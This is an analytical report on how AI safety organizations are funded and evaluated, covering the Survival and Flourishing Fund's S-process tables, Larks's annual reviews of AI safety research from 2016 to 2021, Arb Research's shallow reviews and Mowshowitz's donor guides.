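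By 2026 the panel had more good applicants than it could fund. Mowshowitz would have been happy for their own choices to receive vastly more than the round had to give. Time was also short, as it had been in 2021. More than 200 applications remained after the preliminary evaluation, and the fund expected each recommender to spend about 30 hours on the round, which allows about nine minutes per application with no time for meetings. Mowshowitz regularly spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still thought the process was breaking down. The fund requires recommenders only to skim each application that has a Speculation Grant, so they probably gave many of the zeros behind the 2026 table after a quick look.

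### What the tables record

The next table adds up the totals for each year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its later statements. The estimates are the ranges the fund published before its rounds.

| Year | Estimate | Announced total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (last quarter) | $1–2 million | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $3.3–4.5 million | $5.4 million |
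| 2021 | $17–22 million | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $13–18 million | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $19–31 million | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $6–19 million | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.9 million |
| 2026 (main round only) | $14–28 million | $63.6 million |

The total for 2023 includes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel program funded largely by Tallinn. The total for 2024 includes $4.1 million from a separate round on hardware safeguards for AI. The announcements for all years total about $210 million. In every year except 2021, the total reached or passed the top of the estimate, so the funders have usually decided to give more after seeing the recommendations. An organization's grant can therefore rise even if no one's opinion of the organization has improved.

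Since 2024 the tables have also shown which judges wanted to fund each grant. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) page, the fund added two tracks in 2024, each with its own judges, called recommenders. Freedom Track recommenders look for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, and Fairness Track recommenders look for ways to use AI to help people with little power. Each of these tracks has three recommenders and the Main Track has six. All twelve can fund any eligible applicant.

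Another column shows the allocations of a simulated recommender whose curves are the average of everyone's. Recommenders have no common scale, and one person's 9 may mean the same as another's 90, so in 2025 the fund weighted the curves to give each recommender equal influence. The simulated recommender accounted for $1.69 million in 2024 and $3.58 million in 2025, about a tenth of the recommended money in each year. Its largest allocation in 2025 was $676,000 to FAR AI, a research organization that got $243,000 from all the human recommenders combined.

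A zero in one of these columns does not necessarily mean disapproval. In the 2025 table, 30 of the 88 entries drew money from only one column, and the table does not show why. Some of those applicants probably had only one supporter. Others may have had several, one of whom ranked them first and funded them before the rest got that far down their lists. By then additional money would have done less, so the others spent theirs elsewhere.

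Asterisks, the only sign of open disagreement, mean that one or more recommenders wanted to disendorse a grant publicly. At the start of the 2021 round, a single objection would have kept a grant off the public list, although the funders would still have paid it. The recommenders unanimously gave up that power, partly because anyone who did not use it would have seemed to endorse the grant. Asterisks mark one entry in the 2024 table, for the Charter Cities Institute, and two in the 2025 table, for the companies Ovelle Bio and Zig Zag Technology. No table lists the objections or who made them.

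The tables also leave out most of what a retrospective review would need:

- **Reasons.** Recommenders may publish their own evaluations if they protect their colleagues' anonymity, and Mowshowitz has used later rounds as the basis for public donor guides, but most recommenders have published nothing.
- **Rejected applicants.** If an organization is missing, it may have failed to persuade the panel, failed to get a Speculation Grant, or never applied.
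- **Results of earlier grants.** An organization that wants more money has to apply again, and recommenders may well ask what it did with the last grant. The tables do not record the answer.

### Four organizations in 2024 and 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's two most recent tables that show amounts by track are in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Some organizations' recommendations changed greatly between the two. The four in the next table are MIRI; the Center for AI Safety, which does research and public advocacy; MATS, the mentoring program formerly called SERI MATS; and the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. Percentages are shares of all the money recommended in the round.

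| | 2024 | 2025 | Largest source in 2024 | Largest source in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $54,000 (0.3%) | $1,607,000 (4.7%) | Freedom, $54,000 | Freedom, $1,561,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $1,146,000 (6.0%) | $289,000 (0.8%) | Main, $1,050,000 | Main, $210,000 |
| MATS | $639,000 (3.4%) | $289,000 (0.8%) | Main, $639,000 | Main, $289,000 |
| AI Futures Project | $505,000 (2.7%) | $2,035,000 (5.9%) | Freedom, $352,000 | Main, $1,530,000 |

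MIRI's recommendation rose thirtyfold, but most of the increase was conditional. In 2025 the fund introduced matching pledges, under which Tallinn promised to match money that an organization raised elsewhere. He pledged MIRI up to $1,392,000, and MIRI had to raise the same amount from other donors by the end of 2025 to collect all of it. The remaining $215,000 equals the Speculation Grant that MIRI had already been awarded, so the round added no unconditional money. The software also boosted applicants that accepted matching, because each of Tallinn's dollars would bring in outside money. Part of MIRI's higher figure therefore reflects the terms it chose.

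The panel had changed too. Two of the six Main Track recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. Under the conflict rules Mowshowitz described, they could not have funded it, which may help explain why the Main Track gave it only $46,000. The Freedom Track is a better comparison, because two of its three recommenders, Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, served in both years. Its total grew from $3.3 million to $14.0 million, so one would expect larger grants, but MIRI's share also rose, from under 2% to about 11%. This looks like a real change in what somebody on the panel thought MIRI could do with more money. The change could still have come from the third recommender, who was anonymous in both years and may not have been the same person.

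The Freedom Track gave the AI Futures Project almost the same amount in both years, while the Main Track went from $71,000 to $1,530,000. None of the Main Track recommenders named in 2025 had been named in 2024. In April 2025, between the two rounds, the organization published *AI 2027*, a detailed and very widely read scenario of how AI might develop. Of the four changes, this increase is the most plausible case of recommenders rewarding a result. But a new panel with a larger budget might have given more even without the publication, and the table gives no way to separate the two explanations.

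The fall in the Center for AI Safety's figure overstates its loss. A speculator had already approved $433,911 for it in 2025, and the center was due to receive that sum because it was more than the panel's $289,000. The recommendation for its sister organization for political work, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, fell from $1,621,000 in 2024 to $772,000 in 2025. Together, the two were due about 56% less than the year before, in a round with 80% more money. But the recommenders were estimating the value of *additional* money, which is lower when an organization has found other donors, so a successful organization could lose its grant because others were already funding it.

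One year's recommendation can be a poor measure of the judges' opinion of a grantee, as the figures for MATS show. The fund's panel recommended only $48,000 for MATS in the second half of 2023, compared with $639,000 in 2024. But according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), the 2023 panel made its decisions after Lightspeed Grants had settled on $297,818 for the same program, and took Lightspeed's amounts into account to avoid giving too much. Much of the rise to $639,000, and of the later fall to $289,000, may therefore reflect what other funders were giving rather than a change in the judges' opinion of MATS.

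To treat a change as a judgment of results, one would want the same judges, a similar budget and similar support from other funders in both years. None of the four comparisons meets all three conditions.

### Speculators and panels

Speculation Grants also allow a comparison between one person's early decision and the panel's later one. If the panel recommends more than the speculator gave, the funder pays the difference, and if it recommends less, the organization keeps the full Speculation Grant. The fund publishes the excess, which was $0.85 million in 2024 and $0.59 million in 2025, or about 18% and 8% of the Speculation Grant money counted in the two announcements. Speculators and panels therefore seem to have agreed more in the second year.

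The improvement depends heavily on one grant. In 2024 a speculator awarded $480,000 to the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University, while the panel recommended $32,000. This grant accounts for more than half of that year's excess, and without it the two years would be similar.

The excess also seems to leave out the clearest disagreements, where an applicant got a Speculation Grant and then no recommendation at all. In both years, the published figure equals the sum of the differences for the seven listed organizations whose Speculation Grant was larger than their recommendation. There must have been some applicants with a Speculation Grant and no recommendation, because nearly every applicant that the panel considered had a Speculation Grant, and it would be surprising if the panel had funded all of them. The true gap is therefore probably larger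 than the published figures.

A gap between a speculator's grant and the panel's recommendation does not show that the speculator was wrong, since neither had checked what the money achieved. Speculators also do not always follow the panel. In 2024 one of them awarded the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute $260,000, nearly five times the panel's $53,000. The institute received another $235,000 this way before the 2025 panel recommended $85,000. Either the speculators knew something that both panels had missed, or they gave little weight to the first panel's judgment. Knowing what the institute did with the first grant would help settle this, but the tables do not include that information.

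### The 2026 rounds

The main 2026 round is even harder to compare with earlier years because Moskovitz joined as a second funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists the two donors' contributions separately, and they differ widely. Lightcone Infrastructure got about $3 million from Moskovitz, and $178,000 plus a matching pledge of $493,000 from Tallinn. METR, which tests what AI models can do, got nothing from Moskovitz and up to $2.2 million from Tallinn, two-thirds of it as a matching pledge. METR's funding shows one of the steadier rises in the tables, with recommended grants of $204,000 in 2024 and $548,000 in 2025.

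Of the four organizations above, the AI Futures Project got $1,305,000 and the Center for AI Safety got $135,000 plus a matching pledge of $357,000, all from Tallinn. As of mid-November, the list included no grants to MIRI or MATS for their own work. They may not have applied, and the fund warns that the list may not yet include the most recent recommendations.

The fund also planned three smaller rounds for 2026, of $2–4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It expected to announce the results by the end of November, and the mid-November list did not include them. These rounds have their own specialist recommenders and mostly concern causes other than AI safety.

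### Lightcone Commons

Habryka, who helped develop the S-process, opened it to other donors in the summer of 2026. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a platform with a funding round every three months, which anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year can join. Habryka expected $15–25 million for the first round, including $10 million from Tallinn if other funders put in as much, about $5 million from Moskovitz, and about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund.

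The method is nearly the same. Donors rank projects, evaluators or both, and their money goes to whatever they value most at each point. If several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if one donor would fund a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000. Nobody can block another donor's grant. Habryka also intended to drop the rule that an applicant must first win a Speculation Grant. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field, which should ease the overload that Mowshowitz described.

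Evaluators receive 2% of the money that donors direct through them, so an evaluator who moves $5 million earns $100,000. The fee pays for time-consuming work, but it also gives evaluators a financial reason to recommend spending money when holding it would be better, and to recommend what donors already like. Donors can guard against this to some extent, because they can read most of the evaluations and watch recordings of the evaluators' debates before they commit any money. If evaluators or donors published some of this material, outsiders could see reasons for the grants as well as the amounts, but the platform lets evaluators decide who sees their work.

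The platform does reward people for past grants. A donor can give a trusted person a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round also decides to fund it, the $10,000 goes back into the person's budget. Habryka encourages donors to give larger budgets to people whose grants the evaluators later rate as highly effective. But rounds are only three months apart, so most projects will have little to show by the next one, and the system will mainly reward people for predicting what the evaluators will like. Habryka planned to announce the first recommendations by about 23 October 2026, but no public list of them seems to have appeared by early December.

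## Yearly comparisons of organizations' research with their budgets, 2016 to 2021

A donor who writes under the name Larks tried to assess what organizations produced with their money, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's tables leave out. Near the end of every year from 2016 to 2021, Larks published a long review on the EA Forum that went through the year's AI safety research by organization and compared it with what each had spent. Larks, who worked in finance, likened the task to GiveWell's assessments of health charities and a securities analyst's assessments of companies. When the series began, Larks knew of nobody else comparing AI safety organizations with one another. Within a year, the first review had tied for the most upvoted post in the forum's history.

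### How the comparison worked

Larks covered 14 groups in 2016 and 21 in 2019, including three funders. Each review came out before the year ended, so Larks counted papers from December of the previous year to the end of November. Larks wrote a paragraph on most of the papers, summarizing the argument and giving an opinion of it. Larks asked how much a paper added to what people already knew, and whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written it anyway.

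Many papers had authors from several organizations. In 2016, Larks gave most of the credit to the first author's employer, and favored specialist safety organizations over universities when an author belonged to both. Larks noted the possible objection that a reviewer should not penalize working with outsiders, because it helps the field grow. Later editions listed each paper under the first author's organization and mentioned the others involved.

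Larks then compared this output with the organization's budget. Larks admitted having "failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and, without a direct measure of success to put in a formula, relied on judgment.

From 2018 Larks also estimated each organization's reserves to judge how urgently it needed money. Larks divided the organization's cash and promised grants by the part of next year's budget that other funding did not already cover. For example, an organization with $600,000 in hand and a $1 million budget, of which a funder had committed to pay $400,000, would have one year of reserves. Larks thought a year was usually long enough to raise more. Reserves were not paying for research, and an organization with large reserves had less need to convince donors that its work was worthwhile.

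Some of Larks's other preferences affected the results:

- **Papers over outreach.** Papers are easier to assess, and Larks also believed that governments would adopt useful rules only after leading AI researchers agreed on the problem. Larks thought that campaigning to the general public probably did more harm than good.
- **Location.** Larks slightly preferred organizations outside the San Francisco Bay Area, which is expensive and, in Larks's view, gets too much of funders' attention.
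- **Openness.** Larks wanted safety research to be free to read and gave less credit for books sold at the normal price, whose authors had already been paid. But Larks gave no credit for making powerful AI more widely available.

### MIRI and its private research

This method was hardest to apply to MIRI. In 2016 Larks named five papers as the most valuable of the year, and MIRI had written two of them and part of a third. The most impressive was *Logical Induction*, on how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It treats the probabilities as market prices and limits how much traders can exploit them.

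MIRI had spent about $1.75 million that year, and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford University, about $1.4 million. Larks was more confident that the Oxford institute's work would be useful, because it dealt with the problem more directly. But Larks thought that almost nobody else would do MIRI's research, and that it would matter more if MIRI turned out to be right about how advanced AI would develop. Larks decided to give to both, and somewhat more to MIRI.

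MIRI's 2017 output was harder to judge. Several of its papers that year were clearer explanations of older results. When Larks asked about its main achievements, MIRI pointed to a series of posts on its own research forum. Larks found them interesting but would not give credit for them until MIRI had written them up as papers, because outsiders could not easily assess work in progress. Larks acknowledged that counting the posts would make MIRI look much more productive, and perhaps speeding up, while counting only papers would make 2017 look like "something of a 'down year'". Larks still made a significant donation.

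In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. It had published almost nothing that year. Larks had some sympathy for the policy, because some safety research might help people build dangerous systems, and a funder who insists on seeing everything encourages researchers to publish things they should not. But an organization that publishes nothing might also have produced nothing, or might be fooling itself about how exciting its secret results are, so donors who fund secret work on trust will eventually fund someone who doesn't deserve it.

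Larks considered three substitutes for public disclosure. Large donors could read the private research and vouch for it, but MIRI had not told Larks of any such arrangement. Donors could rely on the researchers' honesty if they completely understood and trusted the researchers' moral principles, but Larks did not think this was true of MIRI or many other organizations. Larks could only hope that employees would reveal wrongdoing while keeping dangerous ideas to themselves. After many years of donating to MIRI, Larks gave it nothing in 2018, mainly because of the lack of disclosure. Larks added that MIRI already had a large budget and large reserves.

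| | MIRI's published work, in Larks's view | Spending | Reserves | Larks's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two of the year's five best papers and part of a third | $1.75 million | not estimated | Larger share of the main donation |
| 2017 | Weaker than 2016, unless forum posts count | $1.9 million | not estimated | Significant donation |
| 2018 | Almost nothing | $3.75 million | about 1.5 years | No donation |
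| 2019 | One excellent paper, written with outside researchers | $6.0 million | about 1.4 years | Same concerns about secrecy |

The excellent 2019 paper was about what might happen if training produced an AI system with goals different from those it was trained for. One such paper was little output for an organization whose spending had more than tripled in three years. MIRI wrote in its annual report that progress had been slower than expected. Larks gave this little weight, reasoning that organizations differ more in how optimistic they sound than in how well they are doing.

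Larks made the 2018 decision without being able to see MIRI's research, and so could not compare its output with its budget or judge whether the research had become worse. There were also no sales figures, which a securities analyst could have used instead.

### Where Larks gave money

Larks published the donation decisions in rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Anyone can decode it in seconds. Larks wanted readers to reach their own conclusions first, since many were choosing where to donate and might otherwise have copied the decisions.

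In the decoded 2016 entry, Larks lists donations to MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute and a smaller one to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a tiny group that studies AI among other dangers. In 2017 Larks made significant donations to MIRI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and a much smaller one to AI Impacts, which researches when and how advanced AI might arrive.

Larks thought the field had done well in 2017, because AI safety was becoming a mainstream subject. But it was a difficult year for a donor, because some of the organizations doing the best work already had enough money, and MIRI's work had become harder to judge. Larks's favorite paper of the year, on training AI systems from people's judgments of their behavior, came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which were too well funded for a small donation to make a difference. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*,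 arguably the best paper of 2016, was mostly by researchers at Google and two universities, where a small donation wouldn't have made a difference either.

The decision for 2018 was much longer and covered nearly every organization. Larks gave to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute again and, for the first time, to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. The table lists the organizations for which Larks had an estimate of reserves, starting with the one that had the least. The figure for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is calculated from the money it held and its target budget.

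| | Reserves, in years | Budget for 2019 | Donation in 2018? | Larks's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | 0.5 | $1 million | No | Needed money slightly less than some others |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 0.6 | $500,000 | Yes | High output on a very small budget |
| AI Impacts | just over 1 | $360,000 | No | Had enough to try its planned expansion |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 1.25 | $1 million | No | Compared badly with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute |
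| MIRI | 1.5 | $4.8 million | No | Did not disclose its research |
| Foundational Research Institute | 1.5 | $925,000 | No | Seemed to have enough money |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2 | $3 million | Yes | Quality and volume of work |

Reserves evidently had little influence on these choices. Ought, which tested ways of breaking hard questions into easier ones, had the smallest reserves and received nothing, although Larks was torn about it. The Center for Human-Compatible AI had the largest reserves, twice what Larks considered sufficient, and received a donation. Ought had applied to Open Philanthropy for more money, which may explain why Larks was less worried about it, but Larks did not say so.

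The donations did not follow the quality of the papers alone, either. Larks called seven papers excellent in the 2018 review: two from the Future of Humanity Institute, two from OpenAI, one from DeepMind, one from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, and one from researchers outside the organizations under review. None came from the two organizations that received money, although Larks praised a newsletter produced at the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

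There were practical reasons for this. OpenAI and DeepMind did not need small donations. The two Oxford institutes could not hire a researcher until they had the money for the whole contract, which lasted four or five years, so a researcher who cost $100,000 a year would require $400,000 or $500,000 in advance. The Future of Humanity Institute had also just received $13.4 million from Open Philanthropy and did not answer Larks's emails about donations.

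Larks also announced a plan in 2018 to start paying individual researchers for useful work they had already done, without requiring them to apply or promise anything. This would avoid much of the uncertainty that reviewers of ordinary grants face, because the donor could read the work before paying for it. It would not help researchers who needed money to live on while doing the work.

### The later editions

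In 2019 Larks extended the review to funds that make grants on donors' behalf. Larks had complained in 2017 that the Long-Term Future Fund, then run by Beckstead, had made one fairly small AI safety grant and kept 96% of its money. The fund's new team impressed Larks much more, particularly with its grants for individual research, events and online platforms, although Larks was generally skeptical of upskilling grants. Over a quarter of the money the team recommended was for major organizations. Larks thought donors could assess those organizations themselves and would probably regard such grants as a mild "tax" on their donations to the fund.

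The 2020 review persuaded at least one reader to lean further toward donating to the Long-Term Future Fund. Another reader used it to compare organizations quickly when a donation-matching offer opened. Larks probably influenced unreported donations too, so the reviews may have affected some of the budgets that later editions described.

By 2021, some of the best-regarded organizations could not easily take donations or had little need for them. Oxford University had temporarily banned the Future of Humanity Institute from raising money, and the institute could not share its finances. Larks did not know the exact reason for the ban and warned that this made it very difficult to investigate the institute properly. The Center for the Governance of AI, which had just separated from the institute, had about $3.5 million, enough for two or three years, and was not actively seeking donations.

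### Replies from the organizations

Larks usually sent organizations a draft of what the review would say about them, and some asked for changes. In 2017 the Future of Humanity Institute asked to be left out. Larks agreed not to assess it as a place to donate, but said it would have been a strong candidate and praised its publications. In 2018 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which gives university research groups practical support, asked Larks to delete its section after the review had appeared. Larks reluctantly did so and withdrew any suggestion that the initiative might be a good place to donate. Such requests create a selection effect, because an organization that expects a poor assessment has the most reason to opt out. Neither case shows that the organization expected one, and Larks seems to have thought well of both.

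The most substantial reply concerned the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University, whose founding had been announced in 2012. In 2016 Larks found no published research on its website and was disappointed that it had produced none over several years. A year later, the person who had set up the centre explained in the comments that its first researcher had arrived only in autumn 2015. Until then, its only employee had worked part-time, raising money and organizing lectures. The researchers had therefore had about a year to write and publish peer-reviewed papers in a subject that was new to them.

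This was a good defense, because a new organization spends money long before its first papers appear, so comparing one year's spending with the same year's papers makes it look worse than it is. Larks accepted in 2018 that timing might have been the problem and noted that the centre had published more that year. The 2019 review dated the centre's first hire to 2015.

Larks acknowledged the disadvantage to new organizations and considered it appropriate. Larks thought that people who know the founders should fund the early years and that other donors should wait for results, as most investors do with a new company. This is sensible advice for a donor with no inside knowledge. The disadvantage also means that a young organization's low ranking is very weak evidence about whether it deserved its first grants.

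### More money and fewer papers

Comparing an organization's output for a year with its budget gives its average cost-effectiveness. A donor would rather know its marginal cost-effectiveness, which is how much it would accomplish with additional money. Larks understood the difference and hoped the average would be a useful starting point.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute spent about $140,000 in 2018, and Larks discussed nine of its papers from that year, or one for every $16,000. Larks was impressed and donated to it, but warned that small organizations often become less productive as they grow, because their founders work unusually hard at the start. In 2019 the institute hired a second full-time employee and spent about $250,000, but Larks discussed only three of its papers from that year, or one for every $83,000.

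The extra money was not necessarily wasted. The institute told Larks that some papers were due out soon and that it was now putting quality ahead of quantity. Adam Gleave, another donor who had given to the institute, had recommended this change, and Larks had found the advice plausible. An organization that writes fewer but better papers will look less efficient if its output is measured by the number of papers.

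Open Philanthropy had tried to estimate marginal value more directly when it assessed MIRI in 2016. It concentrated on papers by recent employees, since new donations would presumably pay for more people like them. Larks thought this was probably a mistake, because a research organization might hire productive newcomers while its older staff did less and less, much as a company can hide the failure of its main business by buying smaller, faster-growing companies. Larks was right that a donor should want to know about such a decline, but that is a reason to look at everyone's work as well as the newcomers'. Open Philanthropy's question about the value of additional donations was closer to the one a donor has to answer.

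### What the reviews could not count

Larks did not publish a cost per paper, which would have been a misleading way to compare organizations. In 2018, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) spent $1.45 million, and Larks discussed ten pieces of its work, or one for every $145,000. By this measure, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute produced nine times as much work per dollar, but about six of its nine papers were mainly about dangers other than AI, and Larks had read only part of what CHAI produced. In 2021, Larks pointed out that the review would cover all the work of a small organization with one report, but could only sample CHAI's because CHAI published so much.

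Some organizations produced work outside papers. AI Impacts continually revised the pages of its website, so a list of the year's new posts missed much of what its staff had done. The organization responded to the 2020 review with its own list. In 2019 its founder, Katja Grace, had told Larks that most of that year's work was still unpublished. Ought ran experiments and built software, and Larks admitted to understanding Ought less well than the other groups. Larks could see that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had given evidence to the British parliament and held workshops, but had no way to tell what these had achieved.

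Larks also left out many negative judgments. By 2018 the field was attracting a lot of poor work, and Larks argued that ignoring it did harm, because readers without the right connections might never learn that an admired paper was bad. Larks still mostly followed the usual practice of saying nothing. In 2017 Larks had also declined to name papers that made current AI systems safer but probably sped up the arrival of dangerous ones. Readers can therefore take Larks's praise as a real opinion, but a lack of criticism doesn't mean a paper was good.

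### One person's judgment

Larks read a great deal but was not a specialist, and said so. In the 2016 review, Larks admitted to not following the mathematics in one of MIRI's papers, and in the 2017 review called another impressive but admitted to not really understanding it. Larks did not generally check the proofs. Larks considered the technical papers the most valuable, but they were also the hardest for Larks to evaluate.

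Researchers used the comments to correct some of Larks's misunderstandings. A 2017 paper considered two people with different beliefs who agree on what an AI should do for them, and found that the AI should gradually favor the person whose beliefs turn out to be more accurate. Larks thought one of the paper's assumptions must be wrong, since nobody would want an AI to stop helping them because they had been mistaken. A researcher replied that the result was easy to understand as a bet, which both people are happy to accept because each is sure of being right and expects to win. Larks had noticed the surprising result but seems to have missed why the two people would agree to it.

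Larks's low opinion of public campaigning and government action had a greater effect, because it reduced the credit that any organization working on policy could receive. One commenter on the first review was more pessimistic than Larks about the field's prospects, and so favored riskier approaches that might get much of the public to understand the problem. A reader who agreed with the commenter would have to rank the organizations again, but could do so using Larks's summaries and written reasons.

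In 2018 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute gave Larks some information in confidence, and Larks warned that it might have affected the overall conclusion. The institute received a donation that year. Readers could not tell whether the confidential information had helped the institute, so they had to trust Larks, much as MIRI was asking donors to trust its researchers.

Larks also had personal connections to the organizations under review, having been a summer fellow at MIRI, once applied for a job at the Future of Humanity Institute, and had friends at most of the others. Larks disclosed these links in the early editions and reported no financial ties beyond being a donor. In 2019 Larks refused to assess the grants of Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund because of a conflict of interest. By 2021 Larks had many such conflicts and was not free to disclose them all, so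 Larks told readers to assume there could be a conflict involving any organization in that year's review.

The 2021 review was the last in the series. Larks wrote all six while working a full-time job, and the field kept growing during those years. Larks repeatedly apologized for not having time to read some of the work. In the first review, Larks wished for more skill and time to do the job better, but wished even more that somebody else would do it.

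## Donor guides and research surveys since 2021

Nobody has continued Larks's comparison in its original form. Since 2023, readers have had a yearly survey of technical research, two guides to nonprofits by a Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender, and one donor's reviews of AI policy organizations. Each covers part of what Larks covered, but none compares an organization's output for the year with its spending.

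### The shallow reviews

Gavin Leech and colleagues published the first survey in 2023. They wanted to help researchers find out who was working on what and which ideas others had already dropped, and said that, unlike Larks, they were not mainly trying to direct donations. They therefore organized the field by research agenda, meaning a group of papers with similar methods, aims or leaders, often from several organizations. This helps researchers find colleagues but is less useful to donors, who cannot give money to an agenda.

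The latest edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), covers the year to the end of November 2025. According to Arb Research's *Methodology* (2025), it has about 70 agendas and 800 links, up from 300 links in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The team thinks the field grows by about 20% a year, which would account for an increase from 300 links to 360. Most of the remaining increase presumably came from a more thorough search.

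The team gathered more than 3,000 candidate links. These included every paper on the preprint server arXiv with a phrase such as "AI safety" in its title or abstract, all the papers of about 120 researchers, and a year of posts from two discussion sites. A language model filtered and sorted the links, but it missed some kinds of work, so the team went through a cautiously filtered list by hand. The team spent only about two hours on each entry and had no specialist knowledge of most of the subjects. Ten friends in the field reviewed the roughly 80-page draft, and the team asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

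Arb Research's survey still contained some errors. Someone from the company AE Studio commented that the company's entry listed three works with correct links but invented titles, and cited a nonexistent critique with a placeholder for a web address. Arb's team had used language models only for narrow tasks and had watched the results closely, so it is hard to guess how many other entries have similar mistakes.

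In the entry on "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, for example, Arb Research explains how the work might make AI safer, names researchers and funders, and links to a paper arguing that current tests of unlearning are inconclusive. It lists 18 outputs and estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time people work on the subject. That is between 0.4 and 1.8 listed outputs per person, too wide a range to tell whether the agenda was productive.

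The entry gives no budget because the team did not compile public funding figures for 2025. The 2023 edition included some, but they often covered a whole organization. For example, it listed Redwood Research's entire budget of $5.3 million next to each of two of the organization's agendas. Coefficient Giving paid for the 2025 survey and also funds some of the work it covers.

### Agendas that stopped

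The survey is more useful for finding work that ended. It closes with two lists, one of agendas and organizations that are still active but published nothing that year, and a "graveyard" of inactive ones. Arb Research asked people from most of these agendas whether it had missed anything. Larks, by contrast, usually didn't mention disappointing work.

Being listed in the graveyard means only that the work stopped. The method may have failed, or the main researcher may have taken another job or run out of money. A donor who paid for the work would need to know why it stopped before deciding whether funding it was a mistake.

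Research can also continue despite disappointing results. The entry on sparse coding, which includes the sparse autoencoders that Logan Smith's team used with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, has 44 outputs, and only one other agenda has more. But Arb Research's list of Google DeepMind's outputs for the same year includes a report in which the company's interpretability team says that sparse autoencoders did poorly on practical tasks and that it has made the research a lower priority. The team may be wrong, but a donor can learn much more about the method's prospects from its report than from the number of outputs.

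Agendas are difficult to follow from one edition to the next because the team redraws the categories every year. A missing entry can also give the false impression that work has ended. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a researcher noted that the previous year's entry on their work, "Social-instinct AGI", was gone, although they were still working on it. The team put it back, and the 2025 edition seems to list the same agenda as "Brainlike-AGI Safety".

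No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December. After the 2025 survey, the team was considering a continuously updated version. That would help researchers, but unless the team kept dated copies, later reviewers could no longer see what people had believed in a given year.

### Mowshowitz's guides to nonprofits

The shallow reviews leave out policy work, which features heavily in the guides Mowshowitz wrote after serving as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2021, Mowshowitz struggled to find good applicants. *The Big Nonprofits Post* (Mowshowitz, 2024) described "an embarrassment of riches", with more than twice as many applications and consistently higher quality. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reported even more strong applications, many from organizations that were growing beyond what the round could support.

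Part of this change came from the size of the requests. In both guides, Mowshowitz observed that almost everyone seemed eager to double their staff. If every applicant asks for twice as much, a fund will run short of money even if the number of good projects stays the same. But Mowshowitz also thought the projects had improved, and wrote the guides because there were finally good places to send donors.

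The 2025 guide combines findings from the 2024 and 2025 rounds and adds some organizations that applied to neither. Mowshowitz sorts the entries by type of work and gives each organization two ratings:

- **Confidence.** High, medium or low. Even a low rating is a recommendation, and it may only mean that Mowshowitz had too little time to investigate.
- **Funding needed.** Low means that less than about $250,000 would probably cover the need, medium means up to about $2 million, and high means that the organization could probably make good use of more.

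Mowshowitz publishes no negative ratings. He omits organizations without comment if he considers them a poor use of additional money or if his frank opinion would probably not help them. Organizations can also ask to be removed. Most of the fund's applicants in 2024 did not make the list, and readers cannot tell whether he judged a missing organization poorly or did not know about it.

The evidence varies a great deal between entries. Mowshowitz gave high confidence to the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute because it ran polls, which readers can look up, that Mowshowitz thought nobody else would have run. Readers cannot check the main evidence for the Effective Institutions Project, which advises on AI governance. Mowshowitz had confirmed from private information that it helped improve safety practices at a major AI company, but had agreed to keep the details confidential. Mowshowitz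 told donors to make sure they liked the cost per view of Robert Miles's videos, but gave no figure.

Mowshowitz also objects to judging organizations by their cost-effectiveness every year. Mowshowitz argues that people who constantly have to justify their work waste time doing so and start choosing projects that funders will understand. Funders who ask only what one more dollar would do can also reward organizations for spending their existing money on worse projects. Suppose two organizations each have $1 million, one excellent project, and one mediocre project, and each project costs $1 million. One organization sensibly pays for its excellent project and asks donors to fund the mediocre one. The other does the reverse, so it looks like a much better place for the next donation.

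Mowshowitz proposes giving more freedom to people who have done exceptional work, and sometimes rewarding them afterward, much as Larks planned to do. This is reasonable, and probably good for them. It would mean fewer reviews, but each would matter more, because a funder who trusts someone for several years because of their record has to be right about that record.

### Three organizations in successive guides

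The table compares entries in the two guides to show how much of each later entry concerns results. It covers two AI organizations and Balsa Research, Mowshowitz's own nonprofit. Balsa mainly campaigns against the Jones Act, a US law that reserves shipping between American ports for American ships. All three have a high confidence rating in both years.

| | Funding needed, 2024 | Funding needed, 2025 | Results in the 2025 entry |
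|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Medium | None for now | Effects of *AI 2027* on officials and public debate |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | High | High | General praise for its websites and event venue |
| Balsa Research | Low | Medium | Two studies commissioned, and some influence on shipping rules |

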